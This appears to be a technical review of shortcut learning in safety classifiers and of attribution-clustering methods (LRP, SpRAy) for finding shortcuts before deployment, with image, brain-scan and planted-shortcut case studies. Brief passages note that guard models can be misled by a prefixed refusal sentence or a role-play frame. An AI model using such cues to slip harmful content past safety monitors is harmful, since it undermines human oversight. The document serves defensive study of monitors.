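# Finding Shortcuts in Safety Classifiers Before Deployment

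## Safety classifiers and the shortcuts they learn

A safety classifier is a model that labels text, or the internal activations of another model, as harmful or harmless so that a system can block, flag or log it. Companies that sell products built on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text) run these classifiers alongside the language models. Developers also train the language model to refuse dangerous requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this training is not reliable enough on its own. Someone who asks a chatbot for help breaking into a company's servers may therefore be stopped by the chatbot's own refusal or by a separate classifier, which can end the exchange even if the chatbot would have helped.

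### Guard models and activation probes

A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model that reads prompts or responses as text. Later guards followed the design of Llama Guard, released in 2023, which takes a conversation and a list of hazard categories, then outputs a verdict of safe or unsafe and the categories violated. Current guards have 1 to 9 billion parameters and need a graphics processor to answer at a usable speed, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026). They also need a lot of labelled text. *TRACE* (2026) reports that Alibaba trained its Qwen3Guard family on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses.

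An activation probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained on a language model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces for every token (a word or a piece of one) as it processes a message. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. On a model with 7 billion parameters, such a probe has 3,584 weights, and a more elaborate one that covers every layer at every token has 100,352 (Wu and Wei, 2026, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*).

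The probe adds almost nothing to the cost of the service because it uses activations that the language model computes anyway. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that monitoring all traffic with a second, comparably capable language model could double the cost of the service, while their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) ran in under a millisecond, during generation that took 50 to 500 milliseconds. However, each new model needs its own probe, whereas a guard can check text from any source.

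Deployed systems often combine the two. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and a more powerful stage judges whatever the probe flags. This system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which had no probe.

Both kinds of classifier produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system acts. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags at that threshold. AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier can rank examples well but still miss most of the harmful ones at its threshold. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues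 (2026) ran several guards on descriptions of regulatory violations. Qwen3Guard reached an AUC of 0.908, yet at their shipped thresholds the guards flagged only 8% to 22% of the violations.

### What makes a cue a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define it, and fails when the data change. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) compares several definitions, all of which describe a feature that is easy to learn but wrong to rely on. Some researchers call a feature a shortcut if accuracy based on it collapses on new kinds of data, others if its link with the label is not causal, and others if small adversarial changes to the input can overturn it.

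In a standard experiment, a network learns to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, but the digits are red or green and their colour correlates with the answer. Li and colleagues found that the network learned to use colour rapidly at the start of training and relied mainly on the digit itself only later. Colour comes first because training reinforces whatever reduces errors, and using colour reduces them soonest.

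Li and colleagues also measure how much a classifier relies on colour. They use pairs of images from the same class in different colours, and pairs from different classes in the same colour. A classifier that follows colour will wrongly put the first kind of pair in different classes and the second kind in the same class. When the digit fully determines the label, their measure of shortcut bias is the average of these two error rates, which is 1 for a classifier that follows colour alone and 0 for one that follows the digit. But whoever forms the pairs must already suspect that the classifier uses colour.

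The older name for the problem, Clever Hans behaviour, comes from a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in front of audiences in early twentieth-century Germany. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language, which the trainer did not know he was giving. More sums from the same trainer would only have seemed to confirm the horse's talent. A classifier shows Clever Hans behaviour when it reaches the right answers by using a shortcut.

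*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier with excellent test scores that recognised many horse photographs by a source tag in the corner, which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried. When the researchers cut the tag out, the evidence for "horse" weakened sharply, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) recounts a worse example from medicine, in which a pneumonia detector relied on markers that differed from hospital to hospital, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

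The hospital marker carried real information. Someone who knew only which hospital a patient came from could guess the label better than someone who knew nothing about the patient. Such a cue is still a shortcut, because it can often occur with a label in a body of data without making that label true of a particular case. A sentence of refusal in a chatbot's answer is a similar cue. Refusals are usually harmless, but the words "I cannot help with that" do not make the instructions that follow them safe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that such a sentence could mislead some guard models.

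Safety classifiers may also use tone as a shortcut. Sadhu and colleagues tested a probe meant to tell lawful from unlawful conduct in 20 regulatory domains, and compared it with one fitted only to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The compliance probe had a mean AUC of 0.952, and the film-review probe had 0.914 on the same legal cases, presumably because accounts of wrongdoing tend to be gloomier than accounts of good practice. A probe that relies on tone can therefore achieve most of the compliance probe's score, although this does not prove that the compliance probe itself relied on tone.

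### Why an ordinary test set hides a shortcut

Developers usually test a classifier on a random sample held out from the data they collected. A hypothetical case shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a company gathers harmful messages from an online collection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), and 98% of them open with a role-play frame such as "imagine two characters", compared with only 1% of its harmless messages. One classifier learns to detect only the frame. Another judges what the message asks for and makes a few mistakes. The company tests both on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages from the same sources. It then releases both classifiers on a story-writing site, where few harmful requests use the frame but a fifth of the harmless ones do.

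| | Flagged in the test set | Flagged on the story-writing site |
|---|---|---|
| Frame detector, harmful messages | 980 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Frame detector, harmless messages | 10 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Content classifier, harmful messages | 960 of 1,000 | 960 of 1,000 |
| Content classifier, harmless messages | 30 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 |

On the test set, the frame detector scores better on both measures, with an AUC of 0.985, so a company that chooses by score will release it. On the site, its AUC is 0.425, which is worse than chance. A larger test set from the same sources would not have helped, because the added messages would have repeated the pattern. Delzer and Bender point out that test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so the high scores persist through model selection.

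Real safety datasets make such shortcuts easy to learn. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on public datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts. Of the 17 datasets in the final evaluation, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. In those eleven, any feature that identifies the dataset, even the layout of an e-mail, also identifies the label. Fomin argues that a classifier could reach an AUC of 0.99 by learning to tell malicious prompts from benign ones by the formatting of the dataset they came from. The probes did score markedly lower on datasets they had not been trained on.

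Vocabulary can also reveal the label. Wu and Wei found that in many public safety datasets the label can be predicted from the words alone. Sadhu and colleagues found much the same in four of seven public compliance benchmarks. A model that only counted words, with no access to the policy, did so well on those four that they could not show whether a model was doing anything more sophisticated.

Wu and Wei responded by building datasets from minimal pairs, two examples that share all their text except the part that decides the label. For example, one request asks for a printer that can produce passable twenty pound notes, and its harmless counterpart asks about stage money. Words such as "never" could still have appeared mostly on one side of the pairs, so the researchers tracked these words during generation and used them on the opposite side in later pairs. One group of their true and false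 factual statements, about people's given names, still had a spelling cue that let a classifier reach an AUC of 0.85 from single statements. They found and reported this cue, but most datasets have not been checked this carefully.

### Missed harm and wrongly flagged text

The frame detector in the table misses harmful text that lacks the cue and flags harmless text that contains it. The false flags are concentrated among people whose ordinary work involves the cue, such as novelists in the invented case, or security engineers if the cue is hacking vocabulary. The average error rate over all traffic can stay low even when one of these groups finds the service close to unusable.

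Operators do not weigh these failures equally. Harmful requests are a tiny part of normal traffic, so even a low false positive rate produces many wrong refusals. Anthropic reports that its newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month. At that rate, a service with ten million harmless queries a day would wrongly refuse 5,000 of them daily. When Kramár and colleagues set the threshold for their cyberattack probes, they gave false alarms on unrelated traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on "hard negatives" a weight of 2. Hard negatives are legitimate security questions that superficially resemble attacks. These weights are defensible as a business decision, but they mean that errors on harmless text that looks harmful, which are the most likely to reveal a shortcut, count least when the threshold is chosen.

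Those errors can be very common. In tests by Sadhu and colleagues, WildGuard, an open guard model, flagged 75% of the prompts in a benchmark of harmless requests worded to seem harmful. One would expect a rate like that from a classifier that responds to alarming words, but the rate alone doesn't identify the words or rule out a badly placed threshold as the cause.

Arranging classifiers in stages protects against false positives but not false negatives. The second stage can clear a harmless message that Anthropic's probe flags, but it only receives flagged messages, so it can't correct a shortcut that makes the probe miss harm.

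### Looking for a shortcut before release

Two kinds of evidence can expose a shortcut while the classifier is still with its developers. One is attribution, a score for each part of an input (pixel, token or feature) saying how much it contributed to a prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method that passes the output backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the parts of the input so that the shares add up to the output:

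$$R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_d = f(x)$$

Here *f(x)* is the classifier's score for input *x*, and each *R* is the share of that score attributed to one part of the input. For the horse classifier, the source tag received the largest shares.

A probe's inputs are activations, which are harder to interpret than words because a single number in an activation is often involved in many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often first use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to decompose each activation into many units called features. Most features are inactive for any given activation, and researchers hope that each has one meaning. Fomin used an SAE with 131,072 features. A feature's contribution to a linear probe's score is its activity multiplied by the probe's weight for that feature.

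The other kind of evidence is a counterfactual test, which compares predictions on two inputs that differ only in the suspected cue. Pasting the tag onto the Ferrari was such a test. Nothing else in the picture changed, so the tag must have caused the new answer. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap provides. In the invented case, a developer could remove the role-play frame from a hundred harmful messages and show in an afternoon that the classifier was detecting the frame.

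That developer would first have had to think of role-play frames. Attribution can highlight a cue that nobody had thought of, but someone still has to look at the highlighted parts and recognise that they ought not to matter. Nobody can do that one at a time for a hundred thousand inputs, so Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped attributions by similarity, in a procedure they named spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). Such tools worked on photographs, where a stray tag is obvious in a heatmap. For classifiers that work on text and activations, it is still an open question whether and how a developer can find, before release, a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

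## How attribution clustering works and what it found in image classifiers

SpRAy groups the heatmaps, also called relevance maps, of many images. If a classifier recognises some horses by the animal and others by the source tag, relevance will lie near the middle of some maps and in the corner of others. The two kinds of map should then end up in separate groups.

### Relevance maps

The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the classifier's score backwards through the network. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer below. Let $z_{ij}$ be the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j* in the layer above, which is usually the activation of *i* multiplied by the weight of the connection. The output neuron's relevance is the classifier's score, and the relevance of each neuron below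 it is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

The fraction is neuron *i*'s share of everything neuron *j* received. A neuron therefore has high relevance if it contributed heavily to neurons with high relevance. The shares for each neuron *j* add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer, from the output down to the pixels (the conservation property).

For example, a network might have two pixels, two hidden neurons and a score of 10. Hidden neuron A contributes 8 to the score and B contributes 2. Pixel 1 contributes 3 to A and pixel 2 contributes 1, so pixel 1 gets three quarters of A's 8 points of relevance, which is 6, and pixel 2 gets the other 2. The pixels contribute equally to B, so each gets 1 from it. Pixel 1 gets a total of 7 and pixel 2 gets 3, which add up to the score of 10.

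The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 5 from one input and −4.9 from another, the denominator is 0.1 and the shares are 50 and −49. Practical versions of LRP add a small number to the denominator or handle positive and negative contributions separately. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different versions for different models, so a map depends partly on the version used.

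A more obvious way to score a pixel is to measure how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. This shows where a change would matter most, rather than what produced the decision. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared these sensitivity scores with LRP on a network that had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. LRP put relevance on the ball and, later in training, on the tunnel that the network had learned to dig through the wall. The sensitivity scores were high around the ball rather than on it, and did not pick out the tunnel.

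### From maps to groups

SpRAy usually runs on one class of images at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues first shrink every map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. This speeds up the computation and makes photographs of different shapes comparable. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave much the same results. Comparing maps on a grid also means that two maps count as similar only if their relevance falls in roughly the same places.

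The next step connects each map to its *k* nearest neighbours, the maps that differ least from it cell by cell. The connections form a graph, recorded in a matrix *W* whose entry $w_{ij}$ is 1 if maps *i* and *j* are connected and 0 otherwise. The researchers set *k* to the logarithm of the number of maps, which is about 7 for 1,000 maps. If the classifier uses a strategy on only five of the 1,000 images, the maps for those five can't form a completely separate group, because each must have at least three neighbours outside it.

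The degree of a map is the sum of its connections. If *D* is the matrix with these degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the graph Laplacian is $L = D - W$. It measures how well a set of numbers fits the connections. Give each map *i* a number $x_i$, and

$$x^\top L\, x = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2$$

This sum is small when connected maps have similar numbers. If the graph consists of two unconnected pieces, the sum is zero when every map in one piece has the number 1 and every map in the other has −1. Each eigenvector of the Laplacian is a particular set of such numbers, and its eigenvalue is the sum when the numbers are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of unconnected pieces.

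Real maps rarely separate so cleanly. A few links usually run between the groups, and the eigenvalues that would have been zero are merely small. The analyst therefore lists the eigenvalues from the smallest upwards and looks for the eigengap, a sudden jump. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the likely number of groups. To compare classes of different sizes, Lapuschkin and colleagues use a normalised version of the Laplacian, in which *I* is the identity matrix:

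$$L_{\text{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2}\, W\, D^{-1/2}$$

In an example with six maps, maps A1 to A3 have their relevance on the horse, and maps B1 to B3 have it on the tag. The similarity is 0.9 within each group and 0.1 across the groups, instead of 1 or 0. Every map then has a degree of 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.1, so the normalised Laplacian is $I - W/2.1$.

| Eigenvalue | Numbers for A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 |
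|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.29 | 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 |
| 1.43 (four times) | for example 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The second eigenvalue can be checked using map A1, which has two neighbours with the number 1 at similarity 0.9 and three with the number −1 at similarity 0.1. Their weighted sum is 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5, so the eigenvalue is 1 − 1.5/2.1, or about 0.29. The jump from 0.29 to 1.43 is much larger than the one from 0 to 0.29, which suggests two strategies. If the similarity across the groups were 0.6, the eigenvalues would be 0, 1 and 1.25 (four times). The largest jump would come after the first eigenvalue, and the six maps would count as one group.

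A standard clustering algorithm such as k-means groups the maps by their entries in the first few eigenvectors. In the example, every A map has the entries 1 and 1, and every B map has 1 and −1. Analysts often also plot the maps as points in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar items close together.

A person has to work out what the images and heatmaps in each group have in common, because the calculation does not label one group as horses and the other as tags.

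### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers for Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs and 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns in an image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network. The two scored almost the same on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images of the object above other images, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

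Their relevance maps were very different. For the Fisher vector classifier, the eigenvalues for the horse maps had clear gaps after the third and fourth, and the researchers identified four strategies. One group of maps had relevance on the horse and rider, and another on the hurdles and other surroundings of a riding event. The other two groups had relevance on the source tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. The tag maps presumably formed two groups because the tag's position on the grid depended on the photograph's shape.

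When the researchers clustered the network's maps of the same photographs, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue. The same was true when they clustered the photographs directly. The groups therefore reflected how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs, and clustering the photographs alone would not have revealed these groups.

The researchers had already found the horse tag by looking at individual heatmaps, however, so this result shows only that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. Their aeroplane result is stronger evidence. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For an aeroplane in flight, this produced plain blue bands above and below the picture. When they clustered the network's aeroplane maps, one small group had its relevance in those bands. They had missed this when they inspected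 heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

They then tested whether the padding affected the network's predictions. In photographs of aeroplanes, they replaced the repeated pixels with mirrored parts of the picture, random noise or a single colour, or cropped the photograph to a square. The average aeroplane score fell in every case, most with noise and least with sky blue. In photographs of other things, sky-blue padding raised the aeroplane score. Plain padding had a stronger effect at the top and bottom than at the sides, which fits the way people photograph aeroplanes. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes, which may explain why neither its accuracy nor a manual look at the heatmaps had revealed the problem.

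Comparing a classifier's success on images with and without such a cue is simpler, but it can point to the wrong feature because the two sets of images may differ in other ways. Lapuschkin and colleagues made this comparison for hurdles, and both classifiers recognised more of the horses in photographs with hurdles. The relevance maps showed that only the Fisher vector classifier was using the hurdles. The network's relevance lay on the horses and riders, which photographers had often caught from the front in mid-jump, a view the network recognised easily.

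### Ranking a thousand classes

Someone can read through the eigenvalues of 20 classes in an afternoon. ImageNet, the benchmark behind many image networks, has 1,000 classes and more than a million training images. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore devised a score that ranks the classes by how suspicious they look. For each class, they clustered the relevance maps in several ways, for example with different numbers of groups. For each clustering *C* they then calculated a separability *R(C)*, which is high when the centres of the groups are far apart compared with the spread inside each group. The score is the average over the set $\mathbb{K}$ of all the clusterings:

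$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

A class gets a high τ if some of its maps are very unlike the rest. The researchers ranked the classes by τ for VGG-16, a widely used image network, and "laptop" stood out because it contained a large group of nearly identical digital renderings. They showed the same laptop lid from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns printed on it.

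To check the ranking, the researchers looked by hand for suspicious features in the 20 classes with the highest τ scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, a higher τ was a good predictor of such a feature. In the other two sets the ranking was close to chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained a suspicious feature. A high τ is therefore a reason to inspect a class, but the score can't be used to rule classes out. The researchers decided for themselves what counted as suspicious and describe this judgement as subjective.

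The groups include many artefacts that a classifier should not rely on. Pictures of garbage trucks carried a watermark in one corner. Pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl) often showed them on mannequins, and the relevance lay partly on the mannequin's head. The "carton" class had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle and one in Latin letters at the bottom right. Many jigsaw puzzles had a cutting pattern printed over the picture.

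Some of these cues mattered much less to the network's accuracy than others. Anders and colleagues added several of the artefacts to every image in a validation set of 100 classes and measured how far accuracy fell. The jigsaw pattern made accuracy collapse. The garbage-truck watermark surprised the researchers by having only a slight effect, even though its group of maps was easy to see. The Latin watermark also had a weak effect, perhaps because it is small and appears in many classes besides cartons, which makes it poor evidence for any one class. A distinct group of maps with relevance on an artefact therefore identifies a candidate shortcut, but measuring how much harm the artefact can do requires changing the images.

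### Relevance in deeper layers

A watermark is easy to find by clustering because it looks much the same each time and usually appears in the same place. But a mannequin's head can appear anywhere in a photograph and at any size, so two relevance maps may highlight almost none of the same cells even though the classifier used the head as a cue in both images.

For this reason, Anders and colleagues also clustered the relevance of neurons in the middle of the network, which LRP already calculates on its way to the pixels. Neurons in deeper layers tend to respond to the same kind of object even when its position and appearance change, so images in which the network relied on the same cue should have similar relevance there. Delzer and Bender point out that this also helps when cues overlap. A background's texture and colour occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap can't show which of them mattered.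 Deeper in the network, different groups of neurons often respond to texture and colour, so their relevance can separate the two.

The best layer varied by class. For laptops and mountain bikes, τ was highest at the input. Many of the mountain-bike pictures had the same grey border and watermark, which can be captured at the pixel level. For swimming trunks, τ was highest at the fourth layer. To find out which of the 32 groups in this class were responsible, the researchers left out one group at a time and measured how far the score dropped. The two most important groups contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks with no visible artefact. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not be a reason to detect them.

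A program that reported only the most distinct group would have missed this shortcut and presented a harmless group instead. Deeper layers also make the cue harder to identify. Relevance at the input forms a picture that a person can read, but relevance on hundreds of internal neurons doesn't, so the analyst has to infer the cue from the images in the group. Activation probes have a similar problem.

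### What ViRelAy leaves to the analyst

*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes three packages that together automate most of the mechanical work. Zennit computes the attributions, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser. ViRelAy links each original image to its heatmap, its position on a two-dimensional plot, its group label and any additional scores, so the user can select points on the plot and see the corresponding images.

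ViRelAy's user guide, *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, uses the horse classifier as its worked example. The user tries different ways of plotting the maps and chooses t-SNE as the most informative. The k-means groups are not much help here, so the user ignores them and looks for small islands of points. Birds form one even cloud, but horses have several islands, including one shaped like a teardrop. The user selects some of its points, compares the photographs side by side, and eventually sees a copyright notice at the bottom of each. Laying the heatmaps over the photographs shows that the relevance lies on the notices, not the horses.

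The user, not the software, has to pick the class and the plot, decide which island to examine, and recognise that a copyright notice has nothing to do with horses. In the example, the person who wrote the guide already knew about the notices. Someone examining an unfamiliar classifier may see a similar island and not notice what its photographs share, especially if the cue is less obvious than printed text.

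The guide also interprets the even cloud of bird maps as a sign that the classifier has learned a robust strategy, but a shortcut could produce the same pattern. If every bird photograph had the same tag in the same corner and the classifier always used it, the maps would all be alike and would also form a single cloud. Islands appear when a classifier uses a shortcut on only some images of a class. To catch a shortcut that it uses on all of them, the analyst has to look at heatmaps from the main group too.

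### Brain scans

Shortcuts in medical images can be harder to recognize than a copyright notice in a photo of a horse, and even specialists may disagree about whether a cue is one. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied skull-stripping, which removes everything outside the brain from an image. Many research groups do this before they train a network on brain scans. It often makes classifiers more accurate, and the researchers suspected that this was partly because of the new edge it creates around the brain.

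They used 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, and kept each person's scans in the same part of the data. They prepared eight versions of the scans, with or without the skull, and either in greyscale or in black and white at one of three brightness thresholds. Black-and-white images keep the outlines of the brain and its cavities but lose the contrast between grey and white matter, which can also change in Alzheimer's disease. For each version, they trained the same kind of network 30 times, using different samples of the data and different starting weights.

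Removing the skull raised average accuracy from 71% to 82%. Converting the stripped scans to black and white then made little difference, with accuracies of 78%, 80% and 82% at the three thresholds, so the networks could evidently do nearly as well from shape and volume alone. The heatmaps for the normal stripped scans also showed much of the relevance along the edge of the brain. A network that can classify from outlines alone may still use other information when it is available, so these results only suggest that the networks relied on outlines in the normal stripped scans. The heatmaps for the black-and-white versions correlated only moderately with those for the normal stripped version, at 0.51 to 0.58.

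The researchers also tested the networks on 759 scans from their own region of Austria, which they prepared in the same way.

| Version of the scans | Accuracy on the original dataset | Accuracy on the Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|
| Skull present, shades of grey | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Skull removed, shades of grey | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Skull removed, black and white (middle threshold) | 79.6% | 52.2% |

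On the new scans, the advantage of skull-stripping almost disappeared, and a network given only outlines did little better than chance. The researchers found that stripping had shifted the measured brain volumes in one dataset relative to the other, which could explain the drop.

Whether to call this a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for. The brain shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and doctors use its volume to help with diagnosis, so a network that measures volume is using a real sign of the illness. But the volumes produced by this preparation predicted the disease well in one dataset and poorly in another. A developer who had seen only the 82% would have overestimated how well the classifier would work in a new hospital.

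Most of the evidence in this study came from retraining the network on altered images, and SpRAy only supplemented it. In the version with black-and-white images that included the skull, however, SpRAy found a group of maps with relevance on the skull. This was an unexpected lead, because the skull is not an obvious place to look for signs of dementia.

*Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study by the same research group, used SpRAy as its main method. It used 226 iron-sensitive brain scans of patients and 226 of healthy people. One network received scans with the skull removed and was right 77.0% of the time. Another, which received whole scans but was penalised during training for relevance outside the brain, was right 75.9% of the time. The two networks had similar accuracy,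 but their relevance maps formed different groups, and only the second network's groups roughly matched the division between patients and healthy people.

That match appeared only after the researchers had warped every heatmap to fit a standard brain. Without this step, the first network's maps formed several groups that seemed to reflect brain size and the outline left by skull-stripping. After warping, those groups merged. Analyzing the maps with or without warping is reasonable. Warping lets researchers compare the same part of the brain in different people, but it also removes differences in size and position, so an analyst who looked only at the warped maps could have missed a shortcut based on volume.

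Tinauer and colleagues take the match between groups and diagnoses as a sign that the second network had learned more biologically meaningful patterns. Their reading is supported by the network's relevance maps, which highlighted the basal ganglia, a region deep in the brain where iron often builds up in Alzheimer's disease. The match alone would not support it, because a shortcut that occurs only in patients' scans would also separate the patients' maps from the others.

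### Shortcuts that nobody counted

Clustering revealed the aeroplane padding shortcut, which experienced researchers had overlooked in a classifier with good test scores. They did not know what to look for when they ran the clustering, and they confirmed the shortcut by changing the images. This one case is enough to show that an untargeted search can work.

The published results don't show how often such a search works. Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in Pascal VOC or ImageNet, so an analyst who finds five in a dataset can't tell whether it contains five or fifty. The closest thing to such a list is the manual check by Anders and colleagues, but it covered only 103 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the people who did it could record only the cues they recognised as suspicious. The published results probably also make the method look more successful than it is, since a team that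 runs SpRAy and finds nothing has little to publish.

If SpRAy finds nothing unusual, the developer therefore can't tell whether the classifier is free of shortcuts. It may use one on every image, on too few images to form a group, or in a way that the chosen layer and grid don't capture. To measure how often SpRAy misses shortcuts, researchers have to plant them. When Delzer and Bender did so, the method struggled with complex features and very rare groups.

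## Experiments with planted shortcuts

To plant a shortcut, experimenters choose a cue, make it agree with the label in most or all of the training examples, and train a classifier on those examples. They then run a search method on the classifier. Because they know which cue they planted, they can count how often the method finds or misses it.

A classifier may ignore a cue planted in its training data, in which case a search that finds no shortcut is correct. Experimenters therefore need separate evidence that the classifier learned the shortcut, and they usually get it by testing on data in which the cue doesn't predict the label. With two classes and a cue that is either present or absent, there are four groups of examples. A classifier that follows only the cue gets nearly everything right in the two groups where the cue and label match as they did in training, and nearly everything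 wrong in the other two, so its average accuracy over the four groups is about 50%. A classifier that ignores the cue is about equally accurate in all four.

### Nine tests on images

Delzer and Bender ran the most thorough test of SpRAy of this kind. They used five image datasets, each with a task and a competing cue:

- Squares consists of computer-drawn images in which the network must judge whether a small red square is dark or bright. The cue is the brightness of the background.
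- CelebA Smiling asks whether a celebrity is smiling. Every photograph has a watermark in the corner, and the watermark is usually bolder on the smiling faces.
- CelebA Blond asks whether a person is blond, and the cue is whether the person is a man or a woman.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer. They come from two hospitals whose images have different tints.
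- Follicles asks whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow. Growing follicles are usually larger, but size is not a valid criterion.

The researchers made two versions of every dataset except Follicles, with 1,000 images in each. In the symmetric version, the cue agrees with the label for 98% of the images in each class, so two groups have 490 images and two have only 10. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values of the cue and the other is split 98% to 2%, which leaves one group of 10. From each group of 10, the researchers put eight images into training and two into validation. Follicles was too small to resample, so they kept its natural correlation, with at least 93 training images in every group. This made nine settings, and they trained one ResNet-18, a standard network design, on each.

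| Setting | Accuracy on validation images | Average over the four groups in new images | Worst group | Were SpRAy's labels good enough to use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% | Yes |
| Squares, asymmetric | 92.0% | 68.1% | 12.0% | Yes |
| Smiling, symmetric | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% | Yes |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 77.5% | 59.4% | 1.0% | No |
| Blond, symmetric | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% | No |
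| Blond, asymmetric | 89.0% | 76.2% | 40.6% | No |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% | No |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 88.5% | 75.4% | 42.1% | Yes |
| Follicles | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% | Yes |

The networks clearly learned the shortcuts, but to different degrees. On symmetric Squares, the network relied almost completely on the background, and its validation accuracy of 97.5% did not reveal this. The Blond networks relied less on their cue, probably because recognising whether someone is a man or a woman takes many smaller features and is harder to learn than recognising brightness.

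SpRAy had to sort the images by the value of the cue, because several methods for repairing a classifier require a group label for each image. This is harder than revealing that a shortcut exists, because ten suspicious images in a cluster can alert a developer to a shortcut even if the cluster leaves out ten more.

The labels were too poor to use in four of the nine settings. One sentence in the study lists the symmetric version of Smiling among the four, but the tables give results only for that version, so the asymmetric version must be the one that failed. The usable labels varied greatly in quality. They were almost perfect on Squares, but on symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images into a rare group that really had 10 members, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there. The watermark result surprised the researchers because SpRAy's first success had been finding a source tag on horse photographs.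 But that tag was either present or absent, whereas this watermark appeared on every face and varied only in strength.

In two of the failed settings, SpRAy grouped the images by something other than the shortcut. A few images from one Camelyon17 hospital had a black bar across part of each, and in the symmetric version all of these happened to be in the same class. SpRAy separated these images from the rest but did not separate the tints. In Blond, it often grouped images by background colour.

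Delzer and Bender had to treat these as failures because they were scoring SpRAy on the cues they had chosen. A developer looking for unknown shortcuts might welcome them, since a black bar that appears in only one class is the kind of artefact that such a search should find. The researchers did not investigate whether the network used the bar.

### Tuning with the answer in hand

Getting usable labels took a lot of trial and error. The researchers varied the layer they took the relevance from, the number of eigenvectors, how they prepared the maps, and the clustering algorithm. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size, so the researchers had to plot the maps in two dimensions and draw the groups by hand in ViRelAy.

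The choice of layer mattered most. For Squares, a layer in the middle of the network separated dark from bright backgrounds cleanly, while a layer near the output split the main group into fragments. For the other datasets, layers near the output usually worked best. How good the heatmaps looked did not predict how useful the groups were. On the CelebA photographs, heatmaps that made sense to a person could lead to useless groups, and on Squares, worse-looking heatmaps often led to excellent groups.

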